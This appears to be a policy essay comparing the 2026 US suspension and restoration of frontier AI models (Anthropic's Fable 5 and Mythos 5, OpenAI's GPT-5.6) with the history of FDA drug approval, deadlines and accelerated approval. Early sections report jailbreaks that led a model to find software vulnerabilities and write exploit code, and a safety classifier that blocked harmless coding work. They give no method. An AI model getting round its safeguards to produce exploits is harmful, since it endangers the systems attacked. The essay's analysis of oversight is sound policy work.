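On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude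 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig said it knew of no earlier American use of export controls for this purpose.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not describe the security concern in detail, and officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

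Anthropic replied that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If the tests were sound, this is a good argument from marginal risk, because the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also warned that if the government treated every company the same way, withdrawing models over a flaw this narrow would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

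In the government's defense, officials may not have known on June 12 how little the jailbreak added. If a new model might help people attack a power grid, it can be reasonable to suspend it before investigating. Such a suspension still needs a quick investigation and a public explanation. The investigation took less than three weeks, but most of the public explanation came from the company under investigation.

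### What ended the withdrawal

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of the cases Anthropic tested, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

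Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, assign staff and computing power to government testing, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded commitments of this kind. Four weeks after the president signed an order disclaiming any power to require approval, Lutnick also posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

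The 99 percent figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem. It is little evidence about other jailbreaks, since the company built the classifier to stop this one. CAISI's favorable opinion can't explain why the government changed its mind, because it applied to the old safeguards as well as the new. The remaining possible explanations are the classifier, the promises or some unpublished consideration. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

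The public could learn something about whether Fable 5 was safe, but not whether the government had good grounds for withdrawing or restoring it. After the model returned, independent researchers could attack its safeguards and submit their findings through a program Anthropic set up. But Anthropic cited CAISI's tests without giving the results, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation behind the original order.

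This matters more because Anthropic and the administration were already fighting. Anthropic had tried to limit military uses of its models, and the administration was in court defending its decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in Transformer, suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic and were not seriously alarmed by the model. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) is highly critical but accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate. Published evidence could have settled the question. Without it, Bove (2026) could only call the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

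The withdrawal held Anthropic to a higher standard of evidence, but the government itself acted on thin evidence. Hurried, verbal and secret evidence is just as unreliable whether officials use it to stop a release or a company uses it to justify one.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* explains that officials had asked for the limit. The company argued that such a process should not become the norm because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that limits like these could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models, so by then the competitiveness argument conflicted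 with the security argument.

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips, but the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking "within hours" during its own testing before the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI says it fixed them before it released the models to the public on July 9, the day after Axios reported that the administration had given its approval.

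The public launch came 13 days after the preview. That delay is a minor drawback if it helped to close a serious hole, but the American review's contribution is unclear from the published accounts because the British institute reported the jailbreaks. The accounts do show that outside testers can quickly find flaws that a developer missed despite an enormous internal effort.

Commentators with very different politics concluded that the voluntary system was no longer voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress argued that every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. In early August, the administration reportedly completed the framework the June order had called for, but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release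 details. Unlike a drug company, which can read the FDA's standards before it designs a trial, an AI developer may learn the government's standards in private meetings, and its users and critics can't learn them.

On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed the nonbinding White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI in general. Six companies agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by December 31. According to a December 3 White House announcement, they will also form internal safety teams by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

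Auditors could improve on the summer's arrangements, when few people besides developers and officials saw the evidence. Their value will depend on whether they can see the models and raw test results and publish unwelcome findings. The timetable is also awkward, because companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

Anthropic wrote on the day it lost its models that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The FDA's process for rejecting a drug is closer to that description than any process the United States had for AI in 2026.

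### National races in medicine

Americans had a similar argument about drugs in the 1970s. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs that reached patients in the United States and Britain in the decade after Congress tightened drug law in 1962. He found nearly four drugs available only in Britain for every one available only in the United States. Critics called this the "drug lag" and blamed the FDA's requirement for proof that drugs worked.

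A count of drugs can't show which country's patients were better off. The drugs critics wanted for Americans included practolol, a heart drug that British doctors began prescribing in 1970. By the mid-1970s its maker was withdrawing it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and caused dangerous abdominal scarring. Other delayed drugs were valuable, and Americans suffered from waiting for them.

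The United States closed much of the gap without abandoning its standard of evidence. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. A comparison by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2012) found that in the 2000s the FDA typically completed its first review in 303 days, compared with 366 for its European counterpart. When a backlog causes the delay, more staff can speed up decisions without making them less careful. The Defense Department did the opposite when it cut its test office in the name of speed.

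Russia tried to win the race for a COVID-19 vaccine by approving one before starting a large trial. On August 11, 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that the vaccine was the first in the world to be approved. Its developers had tested it on 76 people. Its backers named it Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that reached space before any American one.

The vaccine appears to have worked. Interim results published in *The Lancet* in February 2021 reported 91.6 percent effectiveness, with 16 cases among 14,964 vaccinated people and 62 among 4,902 who got a placebo. Outside scientists pointed to inconsistencies in the published figures and asked for the underlying data, which the developers did not make freely available. Even a good result would not justify the decision made the previous August, because nobody could have known it then.

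Russia also gained little time by approving Sputnik V early. Moscow opened its mass vaccination program on December 5, 2020, three days before Britain began giving people a vaccine that had already been through a large trial. Early approval could not make factories produce doses faster. The haste may also have reduced public trust. In an early 2021 Levada Center poll, 62 percent of Russians said they did not want Sputnik V, though Russians had other reasons to distrust vaccines and their government.

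In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers for drugs that serve national goals. It promises companies that receive one a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. A drug can qualify if it meets a serious public health need or if its maker moves manufacturing to the United States, which the agency treats as a matter of national security. The FDA later added affordability as another way to qualify. Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron received a voucher in November 2025, as the company agreed with the White House to lower its prices.

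The vouchers do not change the legal standard or shorten the trials, and the FDA can take longer if an application is incomplete or unusually complex. For a drug with clear results, a fast review may do no harm. But an American factory or a lower price can leave reviewers with weeks instead of months to find problems in the application, even though neither is evidence that the drug works.

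## The case for requiring stronger evidence first

Someone who badly needs a product also needs to know whether it works. In 1994, some of the AIDS activists who had won faster drug approvals made this point when they asked the FDA to hold off on approving a new HIV drug.

### Saquinavir, 1994

The activists belonged to the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a New York organization focused on AIDS research. They had watched accelerated approval go wrong with ddC, the first drug the FDA officially released under its 1992 rules. Harrington (1996), a TAG leader, recalls that in the only solid clinical study, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The FDA still approved ddC for use alongside AZT, because small studies gave weak evidence that the combination might help. ddC's maker, Hoffmann-La Roche, promised follow-up trials but never carried them out.

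Roche next prepared to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor. Fewer than 300 patients had taken it, for less than six months, and their CD4 counts had risen modestly. On June 16, 1994, the Treatment Action Group (1994) and three allied organizations wrote to FDA commissioner David Kessler, urging him not to invite the application yet.

The activists described a "deadly double bind" for patients who have to choose without good data. If the drug works, people who refuse it may lose months of life. If it does not, people who take it waste time and money and may die sooner. The activists also feared that saquinavir would set a low standard for every later protease inhibitor. Researchers would feel ethically obliged to compare the next drug with saquinavir instead of a placebo, although nobody had shown that saquinavir helped. A new drug could then match saquinavir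 and still be useless, a form of biocreep that starts from an unproven drug.

TAG instead proposed a large, simple trial comparing two doses of saquinavir with a placebo. Almost anyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500 could have joined and kept taking other approved drugs, and a separate program would have supplied saquinavir to patients who had no other treatment options. According to the magazine POZ, TAG wanted 18,000 participants. The trial would have given thousands of people the drug while testing whether it worked, though others would have received the placebo.

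Kessler called the request an "extraordinary plea" in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994). Other activists were furious, and more than 50 organizations united to defend accelerated approval. Roche rejected the 18,000-person trial, but TAG kept pressing, and Roche expanded one of its main trials from 1,500 to 3,000 patients. Abbott Laboratories agreed to test its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, using a TAG design. Patients took either ritonavir or a placebo alongside older drugs of their choice. In February 1996, Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS.

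The FDA granted saquinavir accelerated approval in December 1995. Five months later, Roche reported that the drug prolonged survival in advanced patients when they took it with an older drug. So TAG had not identified a bad drug, and blocking saquinavir until that result arrived would have seriously harmed some patients. Ritonavir is a better example of why stronger evidence is worth requiring. Activists demanded a trial that measured survival, and a company ran it. The trial produced an answer after six months of treatment, though opponents of larger trials often assume that this takes many years.

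TAG did not want to abolish accelerated approval either. Harrington (1995) lists the conditions TAG set in September 1994 for supporting a protease inhibitor: survival trials well under way and likely to give an answer, good results on both CD4 counts and viral load, an acceptable safety record, and a program to supply patients outside the trials.

### Reliable as well as timely

The biostatistician Thomas Fleming made a general version of this argument a decade later. In *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process* (2005), he wrote that patients need "the reliable as well as timely evaluation" of a drug. He asked how having more drugs to choose from helps patients if they and their doctors have worse information for choosing.

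His most disturbing example is a pair of heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. After a heart attack, irregular heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, and both drugs suppressed them very effectively. Between a quarter and a half million Americans a year were taking them. Many doctors were so confident in the drugs that they thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. When researchers finally ran a controlled trial, they found that the drugs tripled the death rate.

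Fleming explains that a surrogate can mislead this badly when it tracks the disease but doesn't capture all of the treatment's effects on the outcome patients care about, including unintended ones. Encainide and flecainide made the heartbeat more regular but also harmed the heart in a way the measurement didn't detect. Researchers usually have to pool many trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome to establish that a surrogate is reliable, so it is often easier to test the drug on the real outcome.

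This is a strong reply to the claim that patients should decide for themselves. A patient on flecainide could feel a steadier heartbeat, but neither the patient nor the doctor could detect the tripled risk of death. Only a comparison between groups could reveal it. The reply is weaker for someone who will die before a trial can finish. Fleming accepted accelerated approval for grave diseases, provided that suitable trials were already in place and the FDA promptly withdrew any drug whose benefit they did not confirm.

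### The incentive to find out

A company that can already sell its product has less reason to learn whether it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug will earn $1 billion if it is approved and stays on the market. A trial costs $100 million and has a 60 percent chance of a good result. If the FDA won't approve the drug without the trial, running it gains the company $500 million on average (60 percent of $1 billion, minus the cost). If the FDA has already approved the drug and will withdraw it only after a bad result, the company keeps the full $1 billion if it never runs the trial, and running it reduces that by $500 million on average.

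Fleming's figures are consistent with this. In 2003, the FDA projected that confirmatory trials for eight cancer products would take an average of ten years from approval to completion. One of the trials, for the lymphoma drug Ontak, had been enrolling eight patients a year. Companies were only partly to blame, because patients have little reason to join a trial when they can get the drug without one.

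A regulator can restore companies' incentive to finish confirmatory trials by withdrawing any drug whose trial falls behind, and the 2022 reforms to accelerated approval gave the FDA more power to do this. Nobody has comparable power over AI developers, who generally don't have to run a confirmatory study. Developers still have an incentive to keep looking for faults, because they lose customers when a model fails publicly. That incentive is weakest for harms that develop slowly and that nobody would trace to a particular model.

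### A standard that gives way

When a regulator accepts weak evidence under pressure, the next company learns that a campaign may be cheaper than a trial. Harrington describes a hearing in May 1994 on d4T, another HIV drug, at which the committee's chair asked an FDA official whether evidence was required, and he said no. She then asked whether it was allowed, and he said yes. This is an opponent's recollection of what may have been a joke, but it shows how little of the standard the activists thought was left.

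TAG told the FDA that if the agency approved saquinavir on the existing data, no other maker of a protease inhibitor would bother to prove that its drug worked. Abbott's trial showed that this was too pessimistic, but Merck came closer to what TAG had predicted. It won accelerated approval for indinavir on surrogate data alone, and a research network later ran the trial that confirmed the benefit, largely at public expense.

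Later events also suggest that one concession can lead to another. Sarepta won further accelerated approvals after eteplirsen, and the exceptions in Anthropic's safety policy grew wider with each version until they replaced the rule. But neither sequence proves that the first concession caused the next, and TAG's campaign shows that pressure can also raise a standard. The sounder conclusion is that exceptions should follow conditions written in advance, as TAG's did, so that a company knows before it designs a trial what it will have to show.

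### One rule for every firm

A legal requirement that binds every company could get both firms in the earlier two-firm race to test fully. A careful company would then not fall behind a hasty one by testing, because both would have to run the same tests.

The FDA regulated both Abbott and Merck, and it offered an easier route to approval. Abbott proved that ritonavir saved lives and received full approval. Within weeks, Merck was selling indinavir with less evidence behind it, so Abbott's extra work gave it only a very short lead. If the FDA had required survival data from every company, Merck would have gained nothing by skipping them. But patients would have waited longer for indinavir, an excellent drug.

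The value of a common rule therefore depends on what it requires, because a rule that is too strict delays every company and one that is too weak lets every company cite it as proof of safety.

### Three appeals about AI in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By Willison's count it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept every company and country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown.

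In June 2026, Amodei argued that frontier models, like cars, airplanes and drugs, should have to pass rigorous tests, and that the government should block or reverse a release that fell short (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and government power to slow development, including by blocking risky training.

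The third appeal, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, was aimed at Amodei's own company, Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety and a broad group of signatories released it on November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. They accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, leaders of groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of accelerating it.

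These appeals differ greatly in how much evidence they would require. The table also includes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| Proposal | Evidence required | Who would judge it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | None yet; the signatories want tools for a future slowdown | Nobody named |
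| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Periodic evaluations of each company and its frontier models | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the companies may pay |
| Amodei's outline, November | A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, plus outside tests and inspection | The company first, then government agencies or outside testers, and evaluators with employee-like access |
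| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November | None | Nobody named |

The draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas drug law puts it on the manufacturer. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster similar in scale and cause to those that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. Amodei's November outline is stronger because it would let the government act during training, before there is a finished model to sell.

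Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to gather evidence. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes to pressure from investors and the AI race. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. Still, the gap between what Amodei recommends for everyone and what his company does alone illustrates the case for a common rule.

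Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling this very substantial when American rivals are "rarely more than a few months apart". The company can shorten or drop such measures at any time. *The MisAnthropic Statement* proposes no better test, but it gives a reason to want one, namely that a company's reputation for safety is not evidence that its models are safe.

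### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape its rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026) has a similar worry, though he wants regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he objects to letting Amodei set its terms while Anthropic is winning the race.

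The history of drug regulation gives this worry some basis. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug firms, while larger ones gained from the weaker competition. The fixed cost of testing explains much of this. A $50 million testing program that is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be ruinous for one with $60 million.

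Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest developers, as California does. They can also judge a proposal by its contents instead of its author. Critics had good reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators. But in November, Amodei made two proposals that an incumbent seeking protection would be unlikely to make. He wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

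### Tests that do not exist yet

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI capabilities are growing much faster than the capacity to check them. A law that required proof that a model would never escape its developer's control would amount to a ban, because no company could comply.

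Some supporters of strict rules would say that if no test can show that a dangerous model is under control, nobody should release it. Drug law treats missing evidence the same way, but this works for drugs because researchers already know how to run a trial that a good drug can pass.

However, a higher standard need not demand proof. Much of the evidence on AI is thin because developers ran the tests themselves, in a hurry, and outsiders saw little of the data. The British testers who found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours needed access more than new science. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators inside the company try to verify or falsify them. Apollo, which itself tests AI models, warns that this will achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

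OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

The rules for late reviews also matter. When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays unapproved. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed AI framework in which a federal evaluation was mandatory, but the evaluator could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Under this framework, a short-staffed agency would approve models by default.

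### Development abroad

Strict rules could also lead AI developers to move to countries without them. Drug regulation suggests a partial answer, because the FDA controls which drugs can be sold in the United States, wherever the manufacturer is based. Roche, a Swiss company, needed FDA approval to sell its drugs there. A country with a large market can likewise require safety evidence for any AI model sold there, so a developer gains little by moving its laboratory.

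That does not help if the danger comes from a model that a foreign government builds for its own use, or one that anyone can download. Amodei proposes restricting exports of advanced chips to China, seeking its cooperation on safety, and using part of the American lead to proceed more cautiously. He rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risks very small would probably take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. On his view,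 the threat of development abroad is a reason to extend the common rule to other countries, and a domestic rule can only provide time to do so.

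## Whether time pressure makes decisions worse

The 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and so hire more reviewers, also gave those reviewers deadlines. Researchers have since compared drugs the agency approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Their work is the best evidence in either field on how time pressure affects safety decisions. It suggests that the deadlines did some harm, though the most striking figures probably overstate how much.

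### How the FDA's deadlines worked

Once a company applied to sell a new drug, the FDA had six months to review it if it was a priority drug, meaning one that looked much better than existing treatments or had no satisfactory alternative, and 12 months otherwise. In 1997 Congress cut the second deadline to 10 months. The agency had to meet these deadlines for 90% of drugs, and rejecting a drug also counted as meeting the deadline.

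The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Congress had to renew the fee program every five years, and it tied renewal to the FDA's record on deadlines. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

The FDA lost no money when it missed a single deadline, but investors, financial analysts and patient groups complained. Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that the damage to the agency's reputation was the main penalty. Once a drug was late, it could no longer help the FDA meet its target, so the agency had less reason to hurry. If the deadlines changed how reviewers behaved, approvals should cluster just before them and drop afterward.

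### Approvals bunch before the deadline

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) looked for this pattern in 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the approval hazard, the rate at which the FDA approved drugs still waiting. They expressed it as a ratio to a common baseline and adjusted for FDA staff size and for which large company made the drug.

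For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the ratio was 2.1 in month four, 17.5 in month six and 1.5 in month eight. Before the deadlines existed, the ratio in month six was only 0.06.

The ratio did not fall steadily after the deadline. It was still 11.1 in month seven, and it rose again to 9.7 in month nine. The FDA can extend a deadline by three months when a company sends in major new data, which may explain the second peak.

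Standard drugs provide a better test, because Congress moved their deadline. Under the 12-month deadline, the ratio was 0.4 in month 10 and 11.7 in month 12. Under the 10-month deadline, it was 7.8 in month 10 and 3.8 in month 12. The peak moved with the deadline, so the deadline almost certainly caused it.

### Later safety problems

The bunching of approvals before deadlines would be harmless if the FDA were only finishing its paperwork on time. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 new drugs from the deadline era, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. They adjusted for disease, year, company experience, priority status and the number of existing drugs for the same disease.

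The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label, were 3.27 times as high for the drugs approved near a deadline, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. These drugs also had about 70 percent more safety alerts. Companies were somewhat more likely to stop selling at least one dosage form of these drugs (an odds ratio of 1.54), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

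These figures are odds ratios, although the paper describes them as differences in probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 10 percent of ordinary drugs get a new black-box warning, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.27 gives a risk of about 27 percent, which is 2.7 times as high. The odds ratio and the ratio of risks are closer for rarer events such as withdrawals.

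The estimates are also very imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawal figure. If the statistical model is right, drugs approved near the deadline did worse, but "seven times" is too rough an estimate to quote as a measurement.

### The dispute with the FDA

Carpenter had published an earlier version of this finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, with physician Jerry Avorn and medical student Evan Zucker. The FDA objected that its own records showed different approval times and released a drug-by-drug list. FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues argued the agency's case in a letter to the journal.

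In July the authors corrected their figures but kept their conclusion. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA had also "missed a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

| Count | Problem | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | Withdrawal or new black-box warning | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
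| FDA's count | Safety withdrawal | 5.7% of 88 | 2.7% of 226 |
| FDA's count | New black-box warning | 11.4% of 88 | 8.4% of 226 |
| FDA's lists combined | Either one | 15% of 88 | 10% of 226 |
| Authors' correction, July 2008 | Either one | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

The FDA reported withdrawals and warnings separately. Combining its two lists and counting each drug once gives 13 troubled drugs near a deadline and 23 other troubled drugs. By July, the FDA and the authors were using groups of the same size, and both had a rate of 15 percent for the drugs near a deadline. They differed about the comparison group, where the authors' 5 percent implies about 11 troubled drugs instead of 23.

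Some of that gap depends on what should count as a sign of a hurried review. At least seven of the FDA's 23 drugs were antidepressants or antipsychotics that got their warnings when the agency warned about a whole class of drugs. A class-wide warning is weak evidence about how carefully any one drug was reviewed. But the group near the deadline has similar cases, such as the diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos, which received their warnings on the same day.

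Neither difference in the FDA's count was statistically significant, but the deadlines could still have increased the risk of withdrawal. The count included only 11 withdrawals, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of that risk. The FDA's figures suggest an effect in the same direction as Carpenter's but smaller, with odds ratios of about 2.2 for withdrawals and 1.4 for warnings. The 2012 study covered more years, adjusted for the disease and included withdrawals in other countries, all of which may have contributed to its larger estimates.

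### Doubtful drugs or hurried reviewers

No one assigned drugs to early or late approval at random. A reviewer with no worries might approve a drug early, while one with doubts might use all the time available. Drugs that raised doubts would then be approved near the deadline more often and cause more problems later, even if the deadline itself had not made any decision worse.

The 2008 study included some checks for this. Drugs approved near the deadline were no more likely to be the first of their kind, to have gone before an advisory committee, or to treat diseases that put many people in the hospital. The 2012 study also matched drugs with similar ones in two different ways. But neither study could measure reviewers' private doubts. Carpenter said in 2008 that nobody could show that two more months would have made the difference for any particular drug.

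The comparison group also mixes very different drugs. The FDA approved Orlaam, a treatment for opioid addiction, in 18 days, and saquinavir, the drug TAG had wanted to test in 18,000 people, in just over three months. Both later had safety problems, but they are in the comparison group because neither was approved near a deadline. Including them makes hurry look less harmful than it may have been. The group also includes drugs such as the antibiotic Ketek, which went through three rounds of review over four years. If such drugs did better on average, the reason may be the extra data that companies supplied between rounds, rather than less pressure in the final month.

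FDA researchers later offered another explanation in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which Nardinelli co-wrote. They found that priority drugs and drugs that already had a black-box warning at approval were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Other easily counted information in the review files generally did not predict these problems. The researchers concluded that reviewers might be unable to avoid them with the data they currently receive.

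This is a good objection to the idea that two more months of reading would let reviewers find every hidden danger. It is a less convincing defense of the deadlines, because reviewers with more time can ask for more data or write a better label. They may also notice things that are hard to count.

Comparisons of drugs from before and after 1992 have not settled the matter either. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes a later study of 748 drugs that found a difference. After up to 16 years on the market, 26.7% of drugs from the deadline era had received a new warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21.2% of earlier drugs. Much else changed between the two periods, including how well doctors and regulators detect side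 effects, so these studies are weaker evidence than a comparison of drugs from the same years.

*Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* found no link between the length of a review and serious side effects among drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002. This is compatible with Carpenter's result, because reviewers can rush the end of a review however long it has taken, and a short review isn't necessarily rushed. The study also found more serious side effects among drugs that went on sale in the US soon after their launch abroad, possibly because reviewers had less foreign experience to learn from.

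### What gets hurried

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm happens in the last weeks of a review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. A label tells doctors which dose to use, which patients should avoid the drug and what to watch for. If a drug damages the liver in one patient in a thousand, but a monthly blood test would catch it in time, the FDA could be right to approve the drug and still cause avoidable deaths by leaving the test off the label.

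Some evidence supports this explanation. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of having to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee, where members usually discuss the label. Drugs near the deadline seemed to miss this step more often than others, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models. The authors say they did not test the explanation itself.

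Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug reviews in 2008 and would later approve eteplirsen, rejected the idea that deadlines made decisions worse. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that she called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. She added that it could refuse approval if it had any question about safety. Officials have that power, but the incentives discourage them from using it. A missed deadline or a rejection is visible immediately, while the harm from a bad label may take years to appear and may never be traced to a rushed review.

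### The December rush

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 percent of the approvals, more than twice the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia.

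Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including more deaths, than other drugs for similar diseases. The problem was worse in Decembers that followed a slow year, when regulators had more to catch up on.

This helps with the weakness in Carpenter's studies, because it is hard to see why dangerous drugs would come up for approval just before Thanksgiving in Washington and just before the Lunar New Year in Seoul. The December drugs were also no more novel than the rest, which is evidence against the idea that regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year. The measure of harm is rougher than Carpenter's, since drugs that more people take attract more reports. The researchers tried to correct for this with American data on how widely patients used each drug.

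They estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the lives that earlier approval saved, so they don't claim that the rush does more harm than good overall. They point out that even if a regulator is too cautious, it should not correct this by reviewing drugs less carefully in December.

### Shorter reviews and fewer reviewers

Carpenter's remedy was to rely less on deadlines and hire many more reviewers. The FDA has recently done the opposite on both counts. In November 2026 it had more than 1,000 open jobs and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Its national priority vouchers also promised decisions in one to two months. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said this timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's conference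 report *DIA*.

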